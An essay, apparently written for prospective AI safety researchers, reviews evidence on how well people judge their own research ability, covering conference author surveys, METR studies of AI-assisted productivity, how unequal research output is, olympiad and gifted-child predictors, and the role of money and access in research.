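A person can't easily tell whether she overrates or underrates her ability in one field from how she judges herself in others. Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence at forecasting baseball, solving pattern puzzles and guessing weights. Neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across the tasks, so somebody who was too modest about her mathematics at university may be too confident about AI safety. The lack of feedback in AI safety makes self-assessment harder still. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) notes that, whichever account of the Dunning-Kruger effect is right, confidence can diverge from performance, especially where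 independent feedback is weak.

Apart from studies in which machine-learning researchers predicted how their own papers would fare, most of this evidence comes from people outside AI research, many of them students. A study of AI safety applicants could show which error is larger in this field. Before choosing whom to accept, a fellowship such as MATS could ask every applicant to predict their score on a work test and estimate their rank both among machine-learning graduates in general and among the applicants. The researchers would also need to pay people who had considered applying but decided not to, so that they would make the same predictions and take the same test. Mentors would grade the answers without seeing names or predictions. The test should include easy and hard tasks, with one set used to measure skill and another to measure errors in self-rating, as in the study by McIntosh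 and colleagues.

If applicants judged their rank among graduates correctly but placed themselves too high among applicants, they would be failing to account for how strong the other applicants were. If people who hadn't applied did equally well on the test but ranked themselves lower, the field would be losing good people because they doubted their ability. The researchers could also check whether women were less likely to have applied than men with the same scores.

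The summer 2026 round of MATS had 2,203 applicants, which would have been enough for researchers to estimate a correlation of 0.3 between self-ratings and ability to within about 0.04 either way. With only the 804 who reached the final stage, the margin would have been about 0.06, and the correlation would probably have been lower because the finalists were more alike.

Test scores don't measure research contributions, so to find out whether self-ratings predict contributions, the researchers would have to follow everyone for several years, including rejected applicants and people who never applied. If they followed only the fellows, they would learn how well self-ratings predict success among people whom mentors had already chosen. They would also have to allow for the help the fellows received, since fellows could do better work because of that help as well as because they were more able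 to begin with.

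## How well machine-learning researchers judge their own work

Machine-learning researchers get clearer verdicts on their work than most people do. They publish mainly at conferences, which accept or reject each full paper within a few months of submission. Two large surveys asked authors for their opinions before the decisions were announced.

### Predictions of acceptance at NeurIPS 2021

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. A few days after the deadline, they asked authors for the probability that NeurIPS would accept each of their papers, and told them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Authors returned 9,907 predictions, covering 6,278 of the 9,034 papers. The median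 prediction was 70%, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of papers.

The respondents' papers weren't unusually good, since only 27% of the predictions were about papers that were accepted. More than 5% of the predictions put the chance of acceptance at 100%, and fewer than 15% put it below 40%.

Predictions up to 35% matched the real acceptance rates quite well. Above 35%, they were unrelated to the outcome, so a paper given a 90% chance was no more likely to be accepted than one given 50%. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every prediction therefore wouldn't correct the problem.

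People usually place themselves too low on hard tasks. Getting into NeurIPS is hard, yet authors surveyed about their submissions placed their papers far too high. They may have overlooked that their rivals, like them, mostly submit papers they think are good enough, a mistake called reference-group neglect. Some may also have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers or co-authors, although they had been promised privacy.

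Rastogi and colleagues compared groups of authors by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of acceptance and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Men scored 0.40 and women 0.44, where lower is better, a small but statistically significant difference. Both groups were too optimistic on average, so women in the survey showed no sign of the modesty that women show when they estimate their IQ.

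Seniority helped a little. The researchers whom NeurIPS had invited to oversee its reviewers scored 0.33 (lower is better) and those it had invited to review scored 0.36, a difference that could be chance. Authors who were in neither group did worse. But anyone who answers 50% for every paper scores exactly 0.25, whatever the conference decides, and answering 25.8% every time would have scored about 0.19. Even the people who knew the process best would have done better by ignoring what they knew about their own papers and giving either of these answers every time. This strongly supports starting from the base rate, which the respondents had in front of them.

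Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time. Ordering the papers by the author's predicted probabilities of acceptance gave nearly the same result. So the predictions contained some information about which of an author's own papers would do better, even though they were poor at separating one author's papers from another's.

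Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed about the order 32% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard or impossible. A 32% rate would also result if there were a right order and each co-author independently found it 80% of the time, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Co-authors talk to each other and probably share some mistakes, in which case each is right less than 80% of the time.

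After reading the reviews, about half of the respondents thought differently of their paper. Even when NeurIPS rejected the paper, more than 30% of the responses showed a higher opinion of it than before.

### Rankings at ICML 2023

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked authors at ICML, another leading conference, to rank their own submissions by quality, and told them that the rankings wouldn't affect any decision. 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. On reviewers' 1-to-10 scale, the top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 and the bottom-ranked ones 4.50. ICML accepted about 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones.

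These differences are modest, as the authors expected. On average, they gave their lowest-ranked paper a 36.6% chance of scoring at least as well as their highest-ranked one, and it did so 42.2% of the time. Their average estimate was less than six points too low, while the average prediction at NeurIPS was about 40 points too high.

In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) then counted citations to 1,527 of the papers over 16 months. Top-ranked papers received about 20 on average, twice as many as bottom-ranked ones. The ratio was about the same for accepted and rejected papers.

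Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one author. That is better than chance, which would produce up to 11 or 12. The sample had 797 authors, so unless many of them ranked papers as tied for first, at most about half of the papers can have been anyone's first choice. Five of the 22 were ranked last by at least one author.

The doubling also comes mostly from a few very successful papers. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for top-ranked papers and 6 for bottom-ranked ones. Authors' rankings may therefore be most useful for finding outsized successes, and of little use for predicting how an ordinary paper will do.

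Su and colleagues conclude that the rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. They compared each author's highest and lowest papers, first by the author's ranking and then by review score:

| Average citations | Accepted, high | Accepted, low | Rejected, high | Rejected, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| By final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

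Among accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. Without it, the gap for the rankings would shrink from 13.5 citations to about 10, and the gap for the review scores would grow from 8 to about 11. The comparison also disadvantages the scores, because ICML used them to choose the accepted papers, so they vary less within that group. The rankings have a clearer advantage among rejected papers, where review scores predicted almost nothing.

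Only 30% of ICML's authors answered the survey, and the most prolific were the least likely to rank their papers. The citation study then excluded about 40% of the ranked papers because they couldn't be matched by title and author list. This could exclude a paper that was given a very different title after a rejection.

Authors may also help their favourites succeed. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding self-citations, and authors had posted their high-ranked and low-ranked papers online at about the same time. The gap was already there in the first two months after the conference opened, which Su and colleagues consider too soon for publicity at the conference to have led to new papers citing the work. But more than half of the papers were online before the authors saw their reviews, so authors could already have been promoting their favourites for months.

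Finally, citations measure attention, and tsvibt argues that the most important problems in AI safety are often illegible. A safety researcher could therefore correctly pick out her most citable paper without knowing which one matters most.

### Why a forced ranking limits boasting

An author who ranks her papers must put some below others, even if she would give each one a 90% chance of acceptance.

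The method that Su and colleagues tested, the Isotonic Mechanism, uses an author's ranking of her own papers to correct their review scores. Suppose reviewers give her four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, and she ranks the third paper above the second. The mechanism finds the closest set of scores that fits her order, which is 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The third paper gains 1.5 points and the second loses 1.5, so the total stays at 22. If she declares all four equally good, the scores stay as they were, as Su and Su point out in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*.

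Su and colleagues used the score from one review of each paper to predict the average score of its other reviews. Correcting that score with the authors' rankings of their own papers cut the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how the researchers combined different co-authors' rankings.

A forced ranking doesn't guarantee honesty, though. The proof that authors do best by ranking truthfully assumes that each extra point on a paper's score is worth at least as much to the author as the one before. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, acknowledge that this is hard to justify empirically. Many authors want as many acceptances as possible. If an author has papers scoring 8 and 5 and the conference accepts anything above 6, an honest ranking gets only the first one in. If she claims the weaker paper is better,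 the mechanism gives both 6.5, and both are accepted.

Several statisticians raised such problems in a published discussion of the experiment. In *From Authors to Reviewers*, Wang and Shi (2025) observed that because conferences recur every year, authors could try different ranking strategies and learn which ones work. They also thought the method was unfair to newer researchers, because an author with a single paper has nothing to rank. At ICML 2023, only 24% of authors had two or more submissions.

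In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accepted that authors might favour papers on which they are first author, or those of students about to look for jobs. They answered the fairness objection by noting that 77% of the papers had at least one author with several submissions. They also recommended that rankings at first be used only where little depends on them. ICML 2026 roughly followed this advice. It flagged papers whose review scores conflicted most with the authors' rankings, so that the people overseeing the reviews could look again, but didn't tell them whether the authors thought the score too high or too low.

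The 2023 rankings had no consequences, and only 59% of authors said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted. The 2026 conference is therefore a better test of honesty. Su and colleagues said in May that they expected to report on it later in the year. A funder who asked applicants to rank their own proposals would face the same problem, especially if people applied every year and discussed their experiences with each other.

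### From papers to careers

Together, the surveys suggest that researchers are better at comparing their own papers with each other than with other people's. An author who overrates all her papers by the same amount will still rank them correctly. Authors have also read all of their own papers closely, but hardly any of the thousands of other submissions.

If the same is true of careers, asking "Which of these two roles would I do better?" will give a person a more reliable answer than asking "Am I in the top tenth?" The answer would help her find her single-player advantage, but wouldn't be enough to find her comparative advantage.

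Neither survey followed anyone's career, and there are reasons to expect the advantage to be smaller in career choices. The surveyed authors were comparing finished papers, while someone choosing between research and operations is comparing two possible jobs and may have tried neither. Overrating also cancels out only if it is about equal for both options. Someone who finds research more glamorous may overrate herself as a researcher but judge her administrative skills realistically, which would make her too likely to choose research.

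The comparison is probably most reliable for someone choosing between two similar projects she has already started. It is probably much less reliable for a student choosing between a doctorate and a government job.

Knowing which of one's options is best doesn't show that it is good enough. About 62% of the papers that authors ranked first among their own submissions to ICML 2023 were not accepted. A funder with limited time could sensibly ask each applicant which of her papers is best and read that one, but the answer gives no reason to prefer one applicant to another.

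### What AI tools do to self-judgment

AI tools have made it harder for people to judge even how fast they work. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

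The programmers were comparing two of their own ways of working, and they still misjudged which was faster. An author with two finished papers can compare them directly, but a programmer did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. People may need to see both results to compare their own options well.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial's results were unreliable, mainly because programmers increasingly refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it (METR, 2026). In the raw data, AI cut the time by 18% for the returning programmers and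 by 4% for the new ones, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that benefited most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from November 2026, avoided the problem by giving every participant the same task and an AI model to work with. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from a better model, not the whole gain from AI.

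People's own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Part of the difference between speed and value may be real, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard the project hardly needs.

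METR had reason to think some answers were too high. Seven people said on at least two questions that their work had become ten or more times as valuable. METR could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, learning about a bias can make people more cautious, although METR notes that they may have overcorrected.

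Output data don't show clearly how large the gain is either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output there, but some of his colleagues disagree. People who feel that AI makes them faster are probably right by now, but they can't reliably tell how much faster.

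Getting faster doesn't necessarily improve a person's rank. If AI doubles Ana's output from 12 experiments a year to 24, and also doubles everyone else's, she still ranks 151st. If she compares this year with last year, she may think she has caught up with researchers whose output has also doubled. She will fall behind if AI helps weaker researchers more than it helps her.

In their rejoinder, Su and colleagues warn that polished writing and elaborate derivations are now weaker evidence of a scientific contribution, because language models can produce much of both. They are thinking of reviewers, but an author could misjudge her own draft for the same reason. A clean derivation is a weaker sign that she understood the problem if a model wrote it.

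It's unclear how far this happens, because METR asked the programmers in its trial about their speed, not about their skill or the quality of their work. Researchers could run a similar trial in which participants grade the work they did with and without AI, then compare those grades with the grades of experts who don't know which is which. Until then, a newcomer can do a few tasks without AI and ask a colleague to grade them along with some she did with it. An employer may care mostly about what she can do with AI, but if she would do badly without it, she may also miss its mistakes, and catching them is a growing part of the job.

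## How unequal research contributions are, and whether early talent predicts them

Misjudging one's rank matters more when research contributions are more unequal. Roughly 600 people work in technical AI safety. If the best six, or 1%, produce 7% of the field's value, each contributes about seven times as much as the average colleague, but the other 594 still produce 93% of the total, so most competent people should simply help. If the best six instead produce 80%, each contributes about 400 times as much as the average colleague, and whether somebody could be one of the six matters more than almost anything else about her.

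Both figures are real, but neither comes from AI safety. The first is the share of citations received by the top 1% of scientists with long careers. The second is roughly the top 1%'s share of the market value of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator. Even in the second case, a person's rank helps her choose a career only if she can estimate it beforehand.

### How heavy the tails are

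O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, counted the papers that 490,185 researchers had published in their field's five leading journals over nine and a half years. In all 54 fields, the counts fitted a power law better than a bell curve, which allows far fewer extreme values. They used these counts, along with data on entertainers, politicians and athletes, to test the assumption, long held by psychologists who study work, that performance follows a bell curve. Their 198 samples covered 633,263 people in total.

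But they included only people with at least one such paper, so the counts could be far above the typical figure but hardly below it. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results may have come from how performance was measured. They argued that a measure must meet seven conditions before anyone uses it to conclude how performance is distributed, including that it reflects what people do and combines several behaviours. A count of papers in top journals also reflects what editors and co-authors do.

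A power law can fit the data better than a bell curve and still be wrong, because many other distributions are also lopsided. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions on 229 samples. In 75% of the samples, the most likely distribution was one whose tail falls off faster than a power law's. In their illustration of an extreme power law, the top tenth of people produce 99.5% of the total output. The distribution they usually found would arise if some people add to their output faster than others, without each success multiplying the next.

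Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people*, advise against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. They ask instead what share of the total comes from the top 1%:

| Measure | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Output in jobs such as cook or mail carrier | 3–3.7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4% |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 7% |
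| World income in 2005 | 21% |
| Market value of Y Combinator companies | over 80% |

Scientists' output, counted in papers, is only slightly more unequal than cooks' output. The two figures for scientists come from a model of physicists' careers, in which the most prolific tenth write about 24% of the papers. 80,000 Hours reports a much higher share, half, for the top tenth in a field. The model's share is probably lower because it leaves out people who publish once or twice and then quit.

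Citations may also exaggerate differences in quality. Commenters on Daniel and Todd's review pointed out that people tend to cite the best-known paper even if the next one is nearly as good. One of them doubted that a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for someone who gets 1,000 more citations, because the runner-up's work is probably not much worse and the best person can build on it.

### A personal factor multiplied by luck

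The physics model comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale forced him to retire.

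Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they wrote more papers per year then. If each of a researcher's papers is equally likely to be her best, and she has written 10 and will write 30 more, the chance that her best is still to come is 30 in 40, or 75%.

Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper's impact is drawn from the same pool, so that physicists differ only in how many papers they write. It couldn't explain why some of them had high-impact papers so consistently. They then gave each person a factor, *Q*, that stays the same throughout the career:

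citations to a paper = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the luck of the particular project, and everyone draws it from the same distribution. On a logarithmic scale, the variance was 0.21 for *Q*, the personal factor, and 0.93 for *p*, so *Q* accounts for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or about 18%, of the variation between papers. A physicist whose *Q* is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times the usual citations per paper, while one standard deviation of good luck multiplies a paper's citations by 2.6.

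Luck averages out over many papers. With the same variances, the correlation between an author's *Q* and the average citations to her papers (both on a logarithmic scale) is about 0.43 for one paper, 0.64 for three and 0.9 for twenty. One or two papers therefore give only an unreliable estimate of a newcomer's *Q* in AI safety, and the estimate is even less certain because nobody yet knows how many citations those papers will have after ten years.

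*Q* is not necessarily talent. Sinatra and colleagues write that it may depend on education or gender, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. Simkin (2021) argues in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that a model in which scientists copy citations from other papers' reference lists could also explain Sinatra and colleagues' finding. He cites studies of repeated misprints in citations, which suggest that about 80% of citations are copied.

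The random-impact rule has also held in other studies, though not always. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that it holds for scientists in general, but not for academics followed around the time they received tenure. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested the rule on programmers who publish software packages, measuring each package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. The timing of a programmer's biggest success was close to random, but slightly more likely to be early in their career.

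Some programmers did consistently better than others, but a lasting personal factor explained only about a fifth of this persistence. The rest was weaker between works that were further apart, as it would be if one success temporarily helped the next. Someone who has had two successes in a row may therefore be benefiting more from momentum than from a lasting advantage. Ibrahim and Zaki found no detectable change after the release of ChatGPT, but their estimate is imprecise and their data end in September 2025, so they can't show the effect of today's coding agents.

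### Inequality that nobody could have predicted

A lottery produces very unequal winnings, even though every ticket has the same chance of winning. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) uses this example to explain why people's past results can differ more than their expected results did beforehand.

Given the variances in the physics model, the most cited 1% of papers would receive about 10% of all citations. If a funder knew every physicist's *Q* exactly and backed the top 1%, those people would receive only about 3% of citations, assuming everyone wrote the same number of papers. If the funder had to judge each physicist from three papers, the share would be about 2%. Over whole careers, the top 1% of physicists actually receive 7% of citations, but partly because they write more papers, which the funder would also have to predict.

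80,000 Hours suggests that in fields like research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. The gains are smaller in the physics model, where moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile in *Q* raises expected citations per paper by about 45%. Expected career citations roughly double between the 80th and 95th percentiles of that measure. The real gap may be wider, since the model covers only people who stayed in physics for 20 years.

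AI safety could also be more unequal than physics. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Ngo, a researcher who has worked on AI alignment and governance, calls research very heavy-tailed. He thinks alignment theory is even more so, because it seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine-learning theory and subtle philosophical intuitions. When success depends on doing several things well, small advantages in each multiply. If a project has ten necessary steps, someone who gets each right 95% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time, while someone who gets each right 80% of the time succeeds about 11% of the time. Ngo offers no data, and nobody has measured the distribution of contributions to AI safety.

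Daniel and Todd recommend that people who are unsure how large predictable differences are should lean towards acting as if they were large. If the best applicant is equally likely to produce 1.5 times or 10 times as much as the runner-up, the best applicant's expected output is 5.75 times the runner-up's. This is a good reason for funders to spend effort on selection, but a weaker reason for a competent person to stay out, because if nobody can tell who will make the large contributions, that person's chance of making one may be as good as anyone's.

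### Olympiad scores and later research

The best evidence that early tests predict research contributions comes from mathematics. Each country can send up to six secondary-school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they each try to solve six problems for up to 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians.

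About 22% of these young problem-solvers went on to a doctorate in mathematics. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones. So even among a few thousand of the world's best young problem-solvers, scores helped predict research achievement decades later.

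The link was strongest at the top. Gold medallists who took a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. This figure depends on a handful of winners, because there were only 145 such medallists. The Fields Medal is also limited to people aged 40 or under, which favours those who started early.

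Participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate than participants from high-income countries with the same score. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Participants from middle-income countries fell in between. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the whole gap would have raised the group's publications by about 10% and its citations by 17%.

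They can't say exactly why the gap exists. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, and students there may need to choose better-paid work over research. Students in some countries may also train harder for the contest, so the same score reflects less ability. Training seems to affect scores. In a 2026 randomised trial, Gaule and his co-authors offered gifted students an advanced course, and those who later reached the olympiad did better on combinatorics problems than students who hadn't been offered it. A funder who compares two people's publications without considering where they started may still be comparing their opportunities more than their talent.

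Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the work to olympiads in other sciences. They report that medallists win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes, and that 3 in 100 gold medallists in mathematics win one, 60 times the rate for people who studied at MIT. Their 2024 version gave lower figures, 5% and about 1 in 56, so the exact numbers depend on choices such as which prizes to count. Even on the higher figures, 97% of the gold medallists win no such prize, and 90% of the prizes go to people who never won an olympiad medal.

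### Gifted children and adult stars

Studies of gifted children also show that early talent predicts later success, but with many misses. In 1921, the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. Many did well, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys his team had tested and turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

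*When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) followed 259 people who had scored at about the level of the top 1 in 10,000 as young adolescents. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 7.5% had tenure at a university. These rates are far above the population average, but most of the group did none of the three. Because the group was not a random sample of researchers, the study can't show how well such scores distinguish between people already in the same field.

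Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict all this in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. They reviewed evidence on tens of thousands of top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. The best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. In chess, nearly 90% of adults in the world's top ten had not been in the top ten as juniors.

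The two findings are compatible. Suppose 100,000 juniors play chess seriously, and one of the ten best becomes one of the ten best adults. The other nine top adults then come from outside the junior top ten. But a top-ten junior had a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the adult top ten, compared with about 1 in 11,000 for every other junior. A funder who wants to pick a few promising people should therefore take early success very seriously, but one who backs only early stars will miss most of the people who end up best.

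Güllich and colleagues also found that top adults had tended to practise several disciplines when young and to improve more slowly at first. This doesn't show that a slow start helps, because people who reach the top without early success must have had other advantages. Among those who reach the top, early success can therefore be unrelated or negatively related to later achievement, even though it raises everyone's chances of getting there.

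### Whether outside geniuses would do well at alignment

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that funders can't get great alignment work simply by paying proven geniuses from other fields millions of dollars each. He says these people became famous in fields where good results can quickly be told from bad, and they may do worse without that feedback. They also probably don't know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor the funders could recognise good work. He concedes that very able people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading have a better chance than a random person.

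Some mathematicians have similar doubts about contests. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes Goro Shimura, who considered many exam problems artificial and thought that young people serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the olympiad. Olympiad problems have known solutions, which contestants have only hours to find, but scores still predict performance in research, where problems can take years and may have no solution. Whatever the contest measures therefore carries over to work with much slower feedback.

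The recruiters' best argument is that it's hard to name anything someone like Terence Tao would lack. He could learn the background in months. Ngo says that newcomers from physics and mathematics often overestimate how much theory they need, because deep learning is a much shallower field than theirs. He also wrote in 2023 that most of the best researchers weren't yet working on alignment. Mathematical talent has carried over to other subjects too. In the 2024 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues counted 11 prizes outside mathematics won by mathematical olympiad participants, more than physics olympiad participants had won in all fields combined.

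Tao might lack interest, or good judgment about a problem that nobody has yet stated precisely, and money can't guarantee either. But recruiters don't need every attempt to succeed. If each of ten eminent researchers had a 5% chance of making a central contribution, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them did. Yudkowsky could accept that arithmetic and reply that the true chance is far below 5%, or that nobody would recognise the contribution.

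Other people in the field think olympiad talent and safety talent are different, and that someone can excel at either without the other. This view is most convincing for experimental work. Ngo writes that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start deep-learning research, and that coding skill matters much more. The argument is weaker for alignment theory, where he thinks exceptional mathematical skill is necessary but not sufficient.

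AI has also reduced the value of the skills that olympiads measure. OpenAI has built a model that performs at gold-medal level on new olympiad problems, and Etingof and Gerovitch advise mathematicians not to compete with AI at producing theorems. A great mathematician who joined AI safety now would be useful mainly for deciding what to prove. Olympiads don't test that ability, and Yudkowsky doubts that great mathematicians have it.

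Few people have made the switch, and their records are hard to interpret. Aaronson, already a leading theoretical computer scientist, spent two years on safety at OpenAI from 2022. His best-known result there was a way to watermark text written by AI, which is useful but doesn't address the problem Yudkowsky has in mind. Paul Christiano won a silver medal at the 2008 olympiad, studied theoretical computer science and helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback. But he came to alignment young and through his own interest, so he fits Yudkowsky's exception as well as he fits the recruiters' case. Many other medallists already work near the field. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, by xquant, lists OpenAI among the four companies that had recruited the most gold medallists, though that doesn't show how many of them work on safety.

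A trial could settle more of this than further argument. A funder could pay 20 prize-winning mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to read about alignment for three months and then work on it for a year, and pay 20 established safety researchers to work on the same list of open problems. Yudkowsky and his critics would first predict the results. Judges from both camps would grade the work without knowing who wrote it, and grade it again five years later. If the outsiders did as well as the insiders, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that outsiders can't find the real difficulties. If the judges couldn't agree on which work was good, that would support his claim that funders can't recognise it, but it would also give everyone less reason to be confident about who the best alignment researchers are.

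MATS could start a smaller study now by asking applicants about olympiad results and checking whether medallists do better research than other fellows with the same work-test scores. Like a study of self-ratings, it would also have to follow rejected applicants. Because it would cover people early in their careers, it would test whether olympiad talent carries over to safety research, but not whether someone as established as Tao would succeed at it.

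Yudkowsky's own proposal is that funders credibly promise to pay large sums for good alignment work once it is done, so that they don't have to predict who will produce it. An unknown researcher could then compete with a famous one, if she could afford to work unpaid until the judges decided.

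## How much depends on money, position and access

A year of research is easier for someone with savings, and easier still for someone whose employer provides a salary, colleagues and computers. Some people conclude that the person best able to make progress on a problem is often whoever already has money, authority, staff or access, regardless of talent. An official who drafts the rules for testing AI models may reduce the danger more than a better thinker who comments on the draft. Similarly, if 50 grantmakers distribute $300 million a year, each directs $6 million on average, enough to pay 40 researchers $150,000 each.

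### Ability multiplied by resources

A simple model shows how resources can outweigh talent:

output = ability × √resources

If output equals ability times the square root of resources, someone with an ability of 2 and 1 unit of resources produces 2, while someone half as able with 9 units produces 3. Doubling a person's output takes four times the resources, so a fourfold advantage in resources cancels out a twofold advantage in ability.

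The person who produces more isn't necessarily the one to fund. One more unit would raise the more capable person's output by 0.83 and the richer person's by only 0.16. If a funder could divide all ten units between them, giving 8 to the more capable person and 2 to the other would be best, and would raise their total output from 5 to about 7.

The model's main omission is whether the person with more resources wants the same outcome. If only half of her output serves the goal, the 3 counts as 1.5, less than the abler person's 2. If she works against the goal, her resources make things worse. An executive at an AI company can delay a dangerous model more easily than any outsider, but may have commercial reasons not to. The model also treats ability and resources as separate, although raising money is a skill and good mentors make people more able.

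In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated a more detailed version from a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions. In their model, output depends on a researcher's productivity, funding and research time. They asked how much salary the professors would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, reasoning that those who expect to do more with extra funding would give up more salary for it. The median researcher would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of funding.

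The square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 on resources. Bertolotti and colleagues put the exponent on funding between 0.2 and 0.6 for about 80% of researchers. Nine times the funding, with no extra research time, would then multiply output by 1.6 to 3.7. The exponent was highest in chemistry and engineering, where equipment is expensive, and lowest in the social sciences.

Differences in productivity accounted for 46% of the variation in output. The rest came from differences in funding and time, and in how much each person's research depended on them. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that redistributing existing resources within broad fields could raise total output by about 160%, which they regard as a plausible upper bound.

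These estimates are based on hypothetical choices and measure how productive researchers believe they are, so an overconfident professor would look productive in the model. The estimates rise with people's publication records, but those records may reflect earlier advantages. Bertolotti and colleagues can't separate such advantages from ability, so the 46% isn't the share due to talent.

### Childhood and family

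Some advantages begin in childhood. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked the patent records of 1.2 million inventors to tax records. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

Exposure to inventors explained part of the difference. Children who moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors if they moved when young. Children who grew up around a particular technology tended to patent in it. Girls were more likely to do so if women in the area had worked on that technology, but men's inventions made no such difference for them. Better schools alone wouldn't produce such specific patterns, so role models and contacts probably matter. Similarly, a student who has never met anyone working on AI safety may never consider it,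 even if she would be very good at it.

Nobel laureates also come mostly from privileged families. In *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences* (2024), Novosad, Asher and colleagues identified the father's occupation for 715 of the 739 people who won prizes in the sciences or economics between 1901 and 2023. They estimated each father's income from what people in that occupation typically earned. The average father was at the 87th percentile, and between 50% and 60% of laureates came from the top 5% of families.

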